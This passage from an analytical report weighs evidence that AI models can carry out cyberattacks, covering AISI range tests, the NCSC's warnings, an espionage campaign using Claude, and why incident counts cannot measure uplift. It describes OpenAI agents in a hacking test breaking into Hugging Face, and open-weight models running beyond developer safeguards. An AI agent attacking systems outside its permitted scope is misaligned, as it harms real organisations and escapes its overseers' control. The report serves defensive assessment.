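GPT-6 Astra improved at each of the first three levels, so its success on Zero Energy doesn't seem to be peculiar to AISI's simulation. But it fell well short of a perfect score on real products, and it failed at the highest level. The difficulty labels are a poor guide to how well a model will do, presumably because people based them on what is hard for people. GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels.

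### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

The NCSC published its own assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, alongside AISI's results. In it, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned organisations to reconsider their defences. Help Net Security reports that he called the result a significant step up. He also said it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

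Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help, but he declined to claim that they could break into every network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports his remark that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can look for the weakest, so the average or best-defended network is the wrong standard for that kind of crime. It is a better standard for espionage, where the attacker wants one particular company's secrets.

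He based his judgement on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees as well as on the test, so it has more support than AISI's range alone could provide. It is still an expert's estimate, because neither agency had measured what share of real networks the models could enter.

Haigh also expected the safeguards to matter less with time. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't enforce restrictions or monitor use. Haigh cites AISI figures that put these models four to six months behind the most advanced ones. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so an equally capable open model would arrive between mid-March and mid-May 2027. This estimate assumes that the lag stays the same and that open models catch up in hacking as fast as they do in general. If it holds, within a few months ordinary attackers will be able to obtain the capabilities measured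 in the test without safeguards.

Diario TI reports that Haigh expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they react in time. He advised organisations to repair flaws in exposed systems within hours rather than days, and to take offline any old systems they can't maintain. He admitted that none of this advice was new, but it follows from the test, because defenders who respond quickly are an obstacle that the models have not yet had to overcome in AISI's ranges.

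### Attacks on real organisations

The most direct evidence of operational success comes from real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. People approved the important decisions, and Claude directed much of the work in between.

This was stronger evidence of operational success than any test at the time, because the targets were real and could defend themselves. The success rate was low, but a spy who gets into a few of 30 chosen organisations may well consider the campaign worthwhile. Anthropic could study how the attackers used its model, which a victim usually cannot do, but its account does not establish how much the model helped them.

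For example, if a group used AI to attack 30 organisations in a similar campaign and broke into four, the incident report would be the same under each of the following hypothetical alternatives.

| Without AI, the same group would have | Extra break-ins due to AI | What AI would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked 30 and broken into 4 | 0 | The amount of human work |
| Attacked 10 and broken into 4 | 0 | The number of attempts, with a lower success rate |
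| Attacked 10 and broken into 1 | 3 | The number of attempts and of victims |
| Attacked nobody | 4 | Whether the campaign happened at all |

An incident report describes only what happened, and a criminal campaign has no control group. Attackers who used no AI are a poor substitute for one, because they may differ in skill, money and choice of target.

O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the UK's NCSC had observed a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers were using agent software built for authorised security testing to look for weaknesses in internet-facing systems. Some organisations lost services and others suffered break-ins.

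The attackers used common tools and exploited no new flaws, but the NCSC said their attacks were faster and more persistent than before, at low cost. Some attackers ran cheap open models. So the skill that AISI found so striking in December, original research against a hardened network, apparently played little part in these attacks. Many of the victims had left known weaknesses open, and attackers had been limited mainly by the labour of finding them. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues had similarly found that AI gave attackers speed and scale rather than new methods.

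Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a similar prediction in November. In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he says an unprecedented rise in incidents is a real prospect because attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, not because AI has created new ways to attack.

An AFP report in The Straits Times says that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget describes an "AI-powered hack" after which some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days. Neither report gives details of what the AI did. "AI-assisted" could mean that an agent ran the whole attack or that a person asked a chatbot to translate an email, so these cases don't yet show how capable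 the attackers' AI systems were.

Other incidents had no human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in response to incidents of this kind that relying on detection afterwards would not be enough. The break-in shows that agents can successfully attack a real company, but it doesn't measure uplift, because the agents weren't helping a person carry out the attack.

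### Why the incident counts don't settle it

Single incidents can't show uplift, and the NCSC's annual figures end too early to confirm the increase it noticed in September. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives the figures for the year to the end of August 2026, when the centre received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant.

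A higher total later would not be enough either. It could rise because organisations had become more willing to report attacks, a hostile state had become more active, or security teams had learned to recognise the traces of an agent. Most failed attacks go unreported, so it is also impossible to calculate a success rate. If agents let criminals make ten times as many attempts and succeed a fifth as often, successful attacks would double while each attempt looked less dangerous.

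The September increase is weak evidence that capability tests give early warning, because it is a single increase with several possible causes. Its timing fits, since Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones range in April and five months is within the usual lag before open models catch up. But attacks on known weaknesses with common tools may have needed much less ability than completing that range.

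Researchers could better judge whether AI is responsible for a rise in attacks by comparing kinds of attack that it should affect differently. The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including flaws in public-facing applications and the misuse of valid accounts. If agents that search for exposed flaws are causing a rise, attacks through those flaws should increase faster than attacks through misused accounts. This comparison would remove the effect of a general increase in reporting. It would still be misleading if AI also helped criminals steal account details, or if a major new flaw appeared in the same month.

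A sudden change in what attackers can obtain would allow a cleaner comparison if researchers had counts from before and after it, as they did when Freenom closed.
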